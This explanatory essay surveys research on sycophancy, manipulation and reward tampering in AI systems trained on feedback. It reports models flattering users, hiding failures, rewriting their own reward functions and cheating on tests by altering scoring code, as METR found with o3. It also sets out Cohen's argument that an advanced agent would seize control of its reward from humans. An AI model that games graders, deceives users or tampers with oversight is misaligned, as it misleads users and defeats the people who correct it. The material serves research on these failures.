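Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have studied people's reactions on a much larger scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements with the AI's, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person did afterwards.

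A Claude model graded each kind of potential in the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's grade, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

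To find out how people felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8 per cent of ratings. For all three kinds of disempowerment, the rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential.

Approval fell well below the baseline when the transcript contained signs that people had actually adopted moral judgements or taken actions that weren't their own. This is partly because the researchers identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than the baseline. They had no reason to mark an answer down if they didn't know the belief was false.

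The comparison can't show that people liked these conversations because of their disempowerment potential. People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers found the same pattern across different subjects, but part of the difference could come from when the conversations took place. The monthly approval rate rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later, while conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common.

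Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that disempower the user, generated 32 answers to each, and had a Claude model label the answers. They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores.

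The share of disempowering answers didn't change substantially as N grew. It would have risen if the preference model favoured them. The model therefore lacked the thumbs data's apparent bias towards these answers, but it didn't make them less common either.

Some of the labels are debatable. In one example, a user with a deadline who hasn't eaten by the afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating first but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The grader labelled the direct answer disempowering, and the preference model scored it much higher, at 0.838 against −0.139. Many people would consider the direct answer more helpful to someone who is tired and hungry. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes labelled answers with identical advice differently because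 only one included a phrase about the user knowing best.

### Does preference data favour agreement?

If people generally preferred answers that agreed with them, even when they were wrong, any model trained on their choices would tend to become sycophantic. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three public datasets of human comparisons. To separate sycophancy from agreement with someone who is right, they had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

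In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The table shows this gap for each dataset, overall and for two kinds of claim.

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
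|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. This counts against the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter people. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large, which the overall average doesn't show. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. They couldn't test this because they examined the datasets without training models on them.

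Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to score answers, which the study found can introduce a similar bias. The researchers had a model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for sycophancy. A small Llama model trained with 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of its test answers, compared with 36.9 per cent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause problems. When they chose 20 values at random, some made the model more agreeable and others less.

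The largest effect in the study came from adding a profile of the user to the conversation, which many assistants now do and which requires no training. The researchers gave 14 existing models 3,298 messages from invented people, with each message designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

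A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect didn't come just from adding text. The effect also weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Because the people and messages were artificial, the 7 points aren't an estimate of how much memory features affect real users. OpenAI had also seen cases where user memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

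### When training amplifies agreement

Preference data can favour agreement only slightly and still produce a very agreeable model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the score that the reward model gives the answer. Training raises the average reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If training reaches the ideal result, then

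change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βr) over the original model's answers. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and it too is calculated over the original model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(βr). If training pushes only gently, this simplifies to

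change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the original rate of agreement.

Strong training can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correction. Agreement rises to about 40 per cent when β is 1 and about 65 per cent when β is 2. If the advantage is only a tenth of a point, agreement rises to just under 22 per cent when β is 1, but to about 40 per cent when β is 10.

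Because of the factor p × (1 − p), the effect of training also depends on how often the original model agrees with the false belief. If it agrees only once in a thousand answers, a one-point advantage with β equal to 1 raises this to fewer than three in a thousand. A model that almost always states the facts correctly produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

Average rewards can also be misleading under strong optimisation. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections score higher on average, so weak optimisation makes agreement slightly less common. But with β equal to 1, the exponential weights the few answers that score 5 so heavily that agreement rises from 20 to about 59 per cent. A developer could see sycophancy fall early in training and then rise.

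The researchers also traced the reward back to the people who compare answers. The reward model can learn to favour agreement or correction only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. For each such pair, the probability that people choose the agreeing answer can be expressed as log-odds, which are zero at 50 per cent, positive above it and negative below it. If the comparison formula from the first section describes people's choices correctly, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

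People can choose the agreeing answer most of the time even when the average log-odds of choosing it are negative. Suppose they prefer it 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. Counting how often agreement wins, as the Meta study did, therefore can't show which way training will push the model.

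Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

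### Fitting the findings together

The condition applies to one prompt at a time, and a chatbot's prompt can include information about the user. In the therapy experiment, agreement raised the reward when the profile described a gameable user and lowered it otherwise. Training could therefore make the model more agreeable with the 2 per cent of users who were gameable and less agreeable with everyone else, even though agreement lowered the average reward across all users.

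Meta's preferences can therefore be weak overall even if amplification is strong on particular prompts. They can't be converted directly into a prediction, because the formula compares the original model's own answers to a single prompt, while the datasets contain answers to many prompts, often from several models.

The differences between datasets may depend partly on who judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. That person may share a mistake in the prompt and choose the answer that matches it, which an independent judge would be less likely to do. On invalid moral claims, the preference for agreement was strongest in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own messages. This is only suggestive evidence for the conjecture, because the datasets also differ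 in their questions, instructions and answers.

Thumbs clicks always come from the person who wrote the message, so if the conjecture is right, they should reward agreement more than independent annotators' judgements do. This could help explain why the thumbs data in Anthropic's study seemed to favour disempowering conversations while the preference model was close to neutral. With best-of-N sampling, a flat result means that the relevant covariance was close to zero on average over the 360 prompts, though it may have been positive on some and negative on others.

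OpenAI's account also fits the condition, because the covariances of several reward signals add up. As an invented example, suppose that on prompts containing a false belief, the primary signal scores corrections 0.3 points higher than agreement on average, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.5 points higher. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, corrections keep an advantage of 0.05, and gentle training makes the model less sycophantic. If it has 0.7 times the weight, agreement has an advantage of 0.05, and training makes the model more sycophantic. A modest change in weights could therefore reverse the direction of training, and a signal that often improves a model could do harm in combination with others.

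The condition describes how training changes a model's answers to a given prompt, so it doesn't explain the effect of user profiles, which change the prompt but not the model. Earlier training may have taught these models to match their answers to the person described, but the Meta study didn't test where the tendency came from.

### Sycophancy and manipulation

A sycophantic model gains approval by matching a view the person already holds, so its answer may leave the person unchanged. Manipulation, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues define it, requires a covert and intentional effort to change the person. The GPT-4o episode and the studies by Bhattacharjee and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues are evidence about sycophancy, and they don't show a model trying to change anyone's mind.

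Anthropic's study found some people whose beliefs seemed to have changed. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them and then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Claude most often contributed to false beliefs by confirming what the user had suggested. Users usually asked for this confirmation, built on it and asked again, and few tested their beliefs against other evidence. In its summary of the study, Anthropic concludes that these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they seek out such answers and Claude provides them. This is a reasonable description of the transcripts, though the company is assessing its own product. The harm can be serious even without manipulation, and users' ratings won't correct it if the users still believe the false claims.

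The experiments by Williams and colleagues come closer to manipulation. The booking model hid a failure from its user and steered them away from a purchase they wanted to make. In the action-advice setting, the model left out drawbacks so that undecided users would act, and their later ratings rose. Users couldn't see why the model gave this advice, and training had rewarded the model for its effect on them.

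Whether the models did this intentionally is harder to establish. Williams and colleagues had a therapy model write out private reasoning before answering, which it hadn't done during training. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's situation. It often expressed a willingness to deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit, and in rare cases it openly stated a harmful aim. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to do. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so it can't show whether the model acted intentionally.

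The experiments also leave out the slow changes in a person's wants seen in the example of Bob. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried training over up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. They called the behavior "feedback gaming" because their models mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. They would reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a person's preferences or values.

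Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Screenshots from one of these platforms show answers similar to those their own models learned to give in experiments. The resemblance is worrying, but a chatbot could also learn such answers from its initial training text, or a user could steer the conversation toward them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same chatbot before and after its training on user feedback.

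## Why influencing the person is a form of reward tampering

Williams and colleagues use "tampering" only for deep and lasting changes to a person. Everitt and colleagues instead say that an agent tampers with its reward when it inappropriately influences the process that produces the reward. That process includes a reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, which turns information about the world into a number. It also includes the sensors or reports that supply the information and, often, some way for the user to update the function.

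When a system learns from a person's reactions, that person helps determine its reward. The household assistant, for example, could raise its reward by altering the program that stores its owner's scores, or by influencing which scores she enters. Kumar and colleagues point out that corrupting a function is no different from corrupting each of its outputs if the agent receives identical feedback. If a dirty kitchen earns an eight every evening, the overnight update is the same whether the owner's standards fell or a fault turned her sixes into eights.

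### Tampering with the function, its inputs, or neither

Designers expect their reward function to match what they intend, at least after some feedback, if certain conditions hold. Usually, these conditions are that the agent won't change the function's source code or interfere with the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues use *reward function tampering* to mean that the agent influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

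Wireheading is the most direct way to tamper with the reward function. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode. The rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. Software might do something similar in some versions of *Super Mario*, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Feedback tampering changes the function through the data or updates that shape it. One of the paper's hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write an update that replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

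An agent can also falsify the information that goes into its reward function without changing the function, which is called *input tampering*. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. Its reward function still correctly rewards arrival, but the location it receives is false.

Reward hacking covers all of these cases, along with cases in which the agent leaves the whole process intact. In one example, a boat in a racing game collected bonus items instead of finishing the race. The score worked as designed but measured racing poorly. Researchers often call this gaming. Kumar and colleagues say that gaming arises when a designer's feedback doesn't represent what the designer wants, and tampering arises when something corrupts good feedback before the agent receives it.

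Each of these has a version that works through a person.

| What the agent does | With a machine | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the reward function | Rewrites the program that computes the score | Changes the standards a rater judges by, as the AI does to Bob |
| Corrupts the feedback that trains the function | Sends itself a false update | Gets its owner hooked on a game so that she enters higher scores |
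| Falsifies the inputs | Exploits a fault in the GPS receiver | Hides an error message from the user who will rate it |
| Exploits a bad measure and leaves the process alone | Collects bonus items instead of racing | Agrees with a mistake the user already believes |

Most of the sycophancy in the previous section counts as gaming under this scheme, because the model exploits users' existing liking for agreement. The booking model that confirmed a non-existent ticket falsified the information its user based the rating on.

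The categories overlap in some cases. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a kind of gaming, since the agent gives the function misleading input without changing the function itself. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, describes a person who gives a good rating to a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. You could say that the system exploited the rater's poor judgement, or that it withheld information from them.

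Whether an agent has tampered depends on what the designers assumed as well as on what the agent did. An owner who asks for help losing her taste for sugar no longer expects her tastes to stay the same. The assistant breaks no condition if it changes them openly and as she asked, but it does break one if it makes her less bothered by a dirty kitchen, which she didn't ask for.

### The path test

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out which parts of a situation an agent might have reason to control. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, and circles represent anything else that matters. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and a dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it makes that decision.

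An agent has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. Both conditions require a causal link, so influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward in a causal diagram. The forum post *incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would like to control the weather. The weather affects the grass, but none of his decisions affects the weather, so controlling it cannot be an instrumental goal for him.

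For the household assistant, at least two paths pass the test:

action → state of the house → owner's score → reward

action → owner's standards and beliefs → owner's score → reward

The system's makers want it to use the path through the house. But the diagram represents the path through the owner's mind in the same way, as it would a path through the reward program. Ward and colleagues note that a path through a person's mind creates an incentive to influence that person even in a single exchange, although longer interactions make the effect stronger.

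The diagram test can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists. For diagrams with a single decision, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that if no path runs from the decision through a variable to the reward, the agent has no incentive to control that variable in any model that fits the diagram. If there is such a path, the paper proves only that at least one fitting model contains the incentive, because an arrow means that one thing *can* depend on another, not that it does. For example, if an owner enters a seven every evening whatever happens, the assistant gains nothing by influencing her. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar exception, in which the agent has no reason to tamper with the reward function because it already gives the maximum in every state.

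An incentive also does not show what a particular agent is trying to do. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an incentive exists if the best policies would benefit from controlling a variable, while intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The paper shows that the same graphical test applies to both, so a missing path also rules out intentional influence.

### Rocks and diamonds

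To compare tampering with code and avoiding a person, Everitt and colleagues put both into a small gridworld. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and its reward depends on which objects are in a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

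where d and r are parameters that can each be +1 or −1. The intended values are +1 for d and −1 for r, but the program starts with them the wrong way round and rewards rocks.

The agent can change the parameters in two ways. Walking onto the user's square sets both parameters to their intended values, and stepping onto a parameter's own square flips that parameter. The designers assume that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the parameter squares.

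Suppose two rocks and one diamond can all reach the goal area. The table shows the best reward per step once the objects are in place.

| What the agent does | d | r | What it puts in the goal area | Reward it receives | Intended reward |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Meets the user and accepts the correction | +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and leaves the parameters alone | −1 | +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
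| Avoids the user and flips d | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent, which maximises the reward it receives, sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. No other setting earns more reward, because every object in the goal area now adds a point. The agent doesn't need to know which objects the user wants.

Avoiding the user increases the agent's reward even before it changes any code, since the uncorrected program gives it 2 instead of 1. Once the agent has flipped d, it has a stronger incentive to avoid the user, because a meeting would cut its reward from 3 to 1. It could also meet the user first and flip r afterwards, which would produce the same final setting. Avoiding the user and stepping on a parameter square both help the agent by controlling d and r. A household assistant that discouraged complaints would be doing much the same thing as an agent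 that walks around the user.

Unlike a real person, the user in this grid stands still, always makes the right correction and can't change their mind, so the agent can evade them but not persuade them. To include manipulation, the grid would need a user whose corrections depended on how the agent had treated them.

In the input-tampering version of the grid, the reward function is correct but can observe only four squares. By visiting a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to this view, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The agent shares this view, so the fakes also hide things it may need to see, which gives it some reason not to add them. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate views. An agent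 and a human judge usually have separate views. In the earlier example, the software assistant that hid its CUDA failure from the user still knew about the error.

### Is the user part of the reward or part of the environment?

Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose simulated recommender learned to polarise its users, use the same diagrams but object to calling influence on the user reward tampering. A recommender's reward function is usually a fixed rule that turns clicks or likes into points, and the agent never alters it. Because a user's interests affect whether they click, those interests are part of the transition function, the rule for what happens next in the environment. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call influencing the user "transition tampering". They add that in Everitt and colleagues' model the intended reward function stays the same whatever the agent does, whereas a user's interests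 change in response to recommendations.

This matters in practice because several designs against reward function tampering rely on assumptions that recommenders don't meet. But whether influencing users counts as reward function tampering depends on what the engineers built. If users' thumbs-up clicks train a reward model, influencing the users changes the reward function, whereas if the system only counts clicks, the function stays fixed. Kumar and colleagues can still call influence on the user tampering in the second case, because they define the true reward by the idealised preferences the user had before any manipulation. That definition treats a person's earlier standards as the correct ones, as Carroll and colleagues' initial reward does, so a designer who uses it risks locking those standards in.

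The classification doesn't affect the path from the recommendation through the user to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation shows how a recommender can get more reward by influencing the user. Each simulated user received 30 political articles. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent.

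Without any polarisation, showing 30 left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average. If 16 right-wing articles were enough to polarise the user fully, showing those and then 14 left-wing articles would earn 12.1 clicks. The recommender therefore gains if it can fully polarise the user within 16 articles. After training, the recommender tested what left-wing users liked and then showed them mostly right-wing articles, even though they were unlikely to click on them. It exploited its influence on every type of user except the centrist.

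The study also proposes a test for whether a recommender has used such a path. The test compares the recommender's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies would make different recommendations in any situation, the recommender is exploiting its influence. The test can establish more than a diagram can, but it is easy to apply only in a simulation, where researchers can switch off the effect and train again.

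### Feedback as an object in the world

In most simulated environments, nothing inside the simulation can affect the channel that delivers the agent's reward. In REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world built by Kumar and colleagues, feedback instead passes through physical objects called registers. The main type is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the difference between their positions, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes the reward it reads. Moving one block corrupts the current value, while moving the other shifts all later values too. The researchers use registers to represent a momentary distortion in what a user reports and a lasting change in the user's preferences.

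In a companion study, Uesato and colleagues trained three agents in a room with small apples worth one point each and a locked door leading to a large apple worth ten. The agent that learned from ordinary rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off, because moving them changed its reward far more than any apple could. Another agent, trained to imitate demonstrations, collected apples and left the registers alone.

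The third agent received advice at each step on how valuable each possible action was, and chose the action with the highest advised value. It never planned a trip to the registers, but collected apples until it happened to come within one move of a register, and then picked it up. A chatbot always has a similar opportunity to tamper with its reward, because it talks to the person who rates it.

Kumar and colleagues argue that *any* feedback mechanism for an automated personal assistant will be open to influence. Whether the assistant asks for ratings or demonstrations, they come from a user who is part of the world it acts on. Some of this influence may be accidental, as when the assistant enlarges the text on the user's screen and parts of a satisfaction survey become harder to notice. The assistant might also persuade the user that the services it can easily automate are the most important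 ones, or that sources critical of it are untrustworthy.

To serve the user well, the assistant needs to predict how they will react, and the same predictions would help it influence them. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect tampering to be harder to avoid when a task requires talking to the supervisor than when it only requires moving objects around.

Their claim doesn't cover every AI system. They accept that the reward channel is secure in many current uses of reinforcement learning, such as when a robot works in a separate area from the computers that calculate its reward. An agent that learns only from data collected before it acts has few opportunities to tamper, although they expect developers to alternate between collecting data, training and deployment. A channel that an agent can influence may still be hard to control. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which recommendation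 algorithms significantly changed how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes, but note that most large studies found only mild effects on political polarisation, in both directions.

In one respect, tampering is less likely in REALab than with a real user, because REALab's agents can complete their tasks without touching a register. When the registers were too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to discover that they could tamper. The experiments therefore show which kinds of feedback give agents an incentive to tamper, but not how often an assistant would find a way to do it.

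### The argument that an advanced agent would intervene

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the more ambitious argument that a sufficiently advanced agent would seek control of its reward even if no reward register were within easy reach. The agent sees only a signal about its goal and has to work out what the signal refers to. If people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

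In their main example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, which removes the problem of choosing a good measure. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Because the camera supplies the reward, the reward will match the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis but not the camera hypothesis.

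The agent then has reason to control what the camera sees and to keep that control. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that it would never stop securing that control, because more energy could always reduce the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. Humans need some of that energy to grow food, and a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete them for it.

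In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind this conclusion and describes cases in which most of them would fail.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would | A system trained for one narrow task may not need to |
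| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Cohen has designed an agent that violates this |
| It has no overwhelming prior bias towards the box hypothesis | A chess program would find "I get reward for winning" far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| Experiments cost it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would give up too much |
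| Its possible actions are rich enough for it to gain lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in an enclosure with its operator may have no way to do so |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win | Cohen offers no exception and considers this clear |

A simple calculation shows how the assumptions about bias and cost work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and a test costs one step's honest reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability p and has n steps left after the test, testing pays when

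0.2 × n × p > 0.8

With 1,000 steps left, the agent should test the hypothesis if it is more than 0.4 per cent likely. With five steps left, the hypothesis would need to be more than 80 per cent likely. Accounting for the difficulty of gaining control would raise both thresholds.

The argument also applies when a person takes the place of the box. In Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the example of an assistant that treats hearing "perfect, that's great" as its reward. It could earn the phrase by being helpful, but it could also interfere with what the microphone picks up or manipulate the user into saying it. Cohen expects a sufficiently powerful agent to cut people out of the process, so manipulation is more likely to matter for an agent that can't. He concedes, for example, that an agent sealed in with its operator might manipulate the operator into rewarding false statements.

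The assumption about lasting control is disputable. One of the interviewers objects that taking over the world is very hard. Cohen accepts that agents advanced enough to do it might be decades away, though he doesn't think a delay of 80 years is likely. He also doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents, since people would switch off any agent that visibly interfered with its own reward. This reply is less reassuring when an agent influences the person who would have to notice the interference, since someone like Bob would have no complaint.

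The most serious dispute is over whether advanced agents will think about the source of their reward at all, and so whether they will form and test the camera hypothesis. The researcher Alex Turner argues that a trained system does not aim at reward. The interviewer's version of this objection compares training to breeding from the best-performing dog in each litter. The dogs get better at the task, but none learns that anyone is selecting them, so none tries to influence the selection.

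Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to learn what each game requires from something it observes, such as the score. This gives the agent a reason to interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls the observation reward. He agrees that a chess program may care only about winning, and describes this as an overwhelming bias towards one hypothesis about where reward comes from. The disagreement is therefore partly about words and partly about whether training gives more general agents a similarly strong bias towards the intended task, which the argument itself can't settle.

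## Whether trained models pursue reward itself

Armstrong and colleagues' child and Cohen and colleagues' advanced agent choose whatever leads to the most reward because their designers defined them that way. Developers instead train a language model by adjusting a network slightly after each of many scored attempts, and the result may or may not aim at its score. Concluding that a model will try to do something because it would raise the reward therefore requires a further argument.

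### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that this step usually fails, and that reinforcement learning probably won't produce agents whose main aim is reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as spotting trash and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training. But training has never strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed, so the robot has no particular reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and it would then put away less trash.

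Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily make a model seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making this their aim.

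Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require far more exploration than a real agent can safely do. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The Q-learning agent in the parents gridworld could explore thoroughly because its world had only twelve squares.

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without learning a model of the world to plan with. Turner accepts that AIXI, which maximises reward by definition, would seize control of its reward, and expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

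Turner also hadn't analysed models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. This gap is important because the robot starts with no reasoning about reward for training to strengthen, while a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders. If the model reasons about what a grader will score highly and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning along with the rest of its reasoning.

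### Reinforcement without a goal

Even if Turner is right, training on people's reactions can still produce manipulation, because it reinforces whatever behavior gets good reactions, whether or not the model represents reward. Williams and colleagues' booking model, for example, could learn to lie about tickets without having good ratings as a goal.

Suppose the household assistant suggests an addictive game on one evening in 20, by chance. Those evenings get better scores, and each round of training doubles the odds that it suggests the game. After five rounds, it does so on about 63 per cent of evenings. If it had never suggested the game, training could not have reinforced the suggestion. But an agent that planned for reward could predict the game's effect and suggest it for the first time after training had ended.

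The analysis of incentives therefore still describes which behaviour training favours. The goals a model has learned matter most in new situations, where past rewards no longer determine what it will do.

### Three cases

A high-scoring system could be a planner built to maximise reward, a model with habits that happened to be rewarded, or a model that has learned to think about what will be rewarded. These systems can behave identically while the grader (the person or program that scores them) rewards what the developer wants, but they should behave differently when circumstances change.

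| Kind of system | It learns that the grader wants something else | It could get reward without doing the task | It believes nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner built to maximise reward | Changes its behaviour immediately | Takes the reward | Has no reason to do the task |
| Model with rewarded habits | Carries on until further training changes it | Does so only if this resembles something it was rewarded for | Carries on as usual |
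| Model that thinks about what will be rewarded | Often changes its behaviour, especially on tasks like those in training | Sometimes does so, if it has a grader in mind | Is hard to predict |

One system can combine these. For example, a chatbot might flatter people out of habit but reason about graders when it writes code.

### Denison and colleagues' curriculum

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning minor gaming could lead language models to tamper with their reward. They trained models on a curriculum of increasingly gameable tasks, starting with sycophancy, and then placed them in a new environment where the models could rewrite their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do.

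Some of the models tampered with their reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at less than 1 per cent of trials. Retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks didn't eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless.

A planner that understood the environment would have tampered far more often, but a set of narrow habits shouldn't have led to any tampering. The result suggests that gaming can generalise slightly beyond the tasks where it was learned. It doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers had arranged the tasks to lead towards tampering.

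### Cheating in frontier models

By 2025, models were cheating on tests without any special curriculum. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered the code that scored its work or looked for the answer the scoring program was using.

The rate of cheating varied widely between tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common across the research tasks as across the software tasks. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks, though these were also harder.

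Misunderstanding can't explain all of this. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. On another task, it planned to cheat in 80 per cent of 20 runs with the original instructions, 80 per cent when told not to cheat and 70 per cent when told not to "reward hack". When told to use only methods the designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95 per cent of runs.

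METR also gave its tasks to people, who could earn more money by scoring higher. It knew of only one case in which a person had cheated the way the models did, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

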